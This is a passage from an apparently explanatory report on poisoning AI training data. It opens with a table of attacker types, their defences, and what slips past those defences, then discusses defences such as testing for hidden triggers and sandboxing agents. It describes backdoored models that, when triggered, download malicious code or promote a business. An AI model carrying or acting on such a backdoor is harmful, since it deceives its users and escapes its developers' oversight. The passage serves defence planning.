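| Dishonest vendor | Reading a sample; testing the trained model | A few plausible examples with an unknown trigger |
| Hacker at a vendor or developer | Signatures and records of changes | Changes made with stolen signing keys |
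| Uploader of a public dataset | Reviewing one version and refusing unreviewed updates | Poison already in the reviewed version |
| User | Limits per account; a delay before training | Ratings from many hijacked accounts |
| Insider | A second person's approval; records of changes | Changes by senior staff who can overrule the reviewer |
| Artist, or owner who feeds crawlers false text | Detectors for known tools; fetching pages again | New tools, and errors that look like ordinary mistakes |

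A single defence would stop nearly all of the attack by a buyer of expired domains if everyone used it, though it also rejects many harmless pictures. Defending against attackers in the other positions takes a combination of measures. For instance, a developer could guard against a dishonest rater by having several people judge each answer and recording who gave each rating, so that it could remove one person's ratings later.

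Web publishers and dishonest vendors are particularly hard to defend against because they write the original data, so the developer has no clean version to compare it with. A developer can reject unfamiliar websites and choose its vendors carefully, but it still has to get text from some source. A senior insider is hard to defend against because they may control the defences.

Two kinds of defence don't depend on who planted the poison. A developer can test the finished model for hidden behaviour, though this often fails when nobody knows the trigger. Whoever runs an agent can check its commands before they take effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends running agents with few permissions in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures could stop a poisoned model from downloading malicious code, whether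 the poison came from a commenter or an employee. They wouldn't help with a model poisoned to recommend a particular plumbing firm, because it would never issue a suspicious command.
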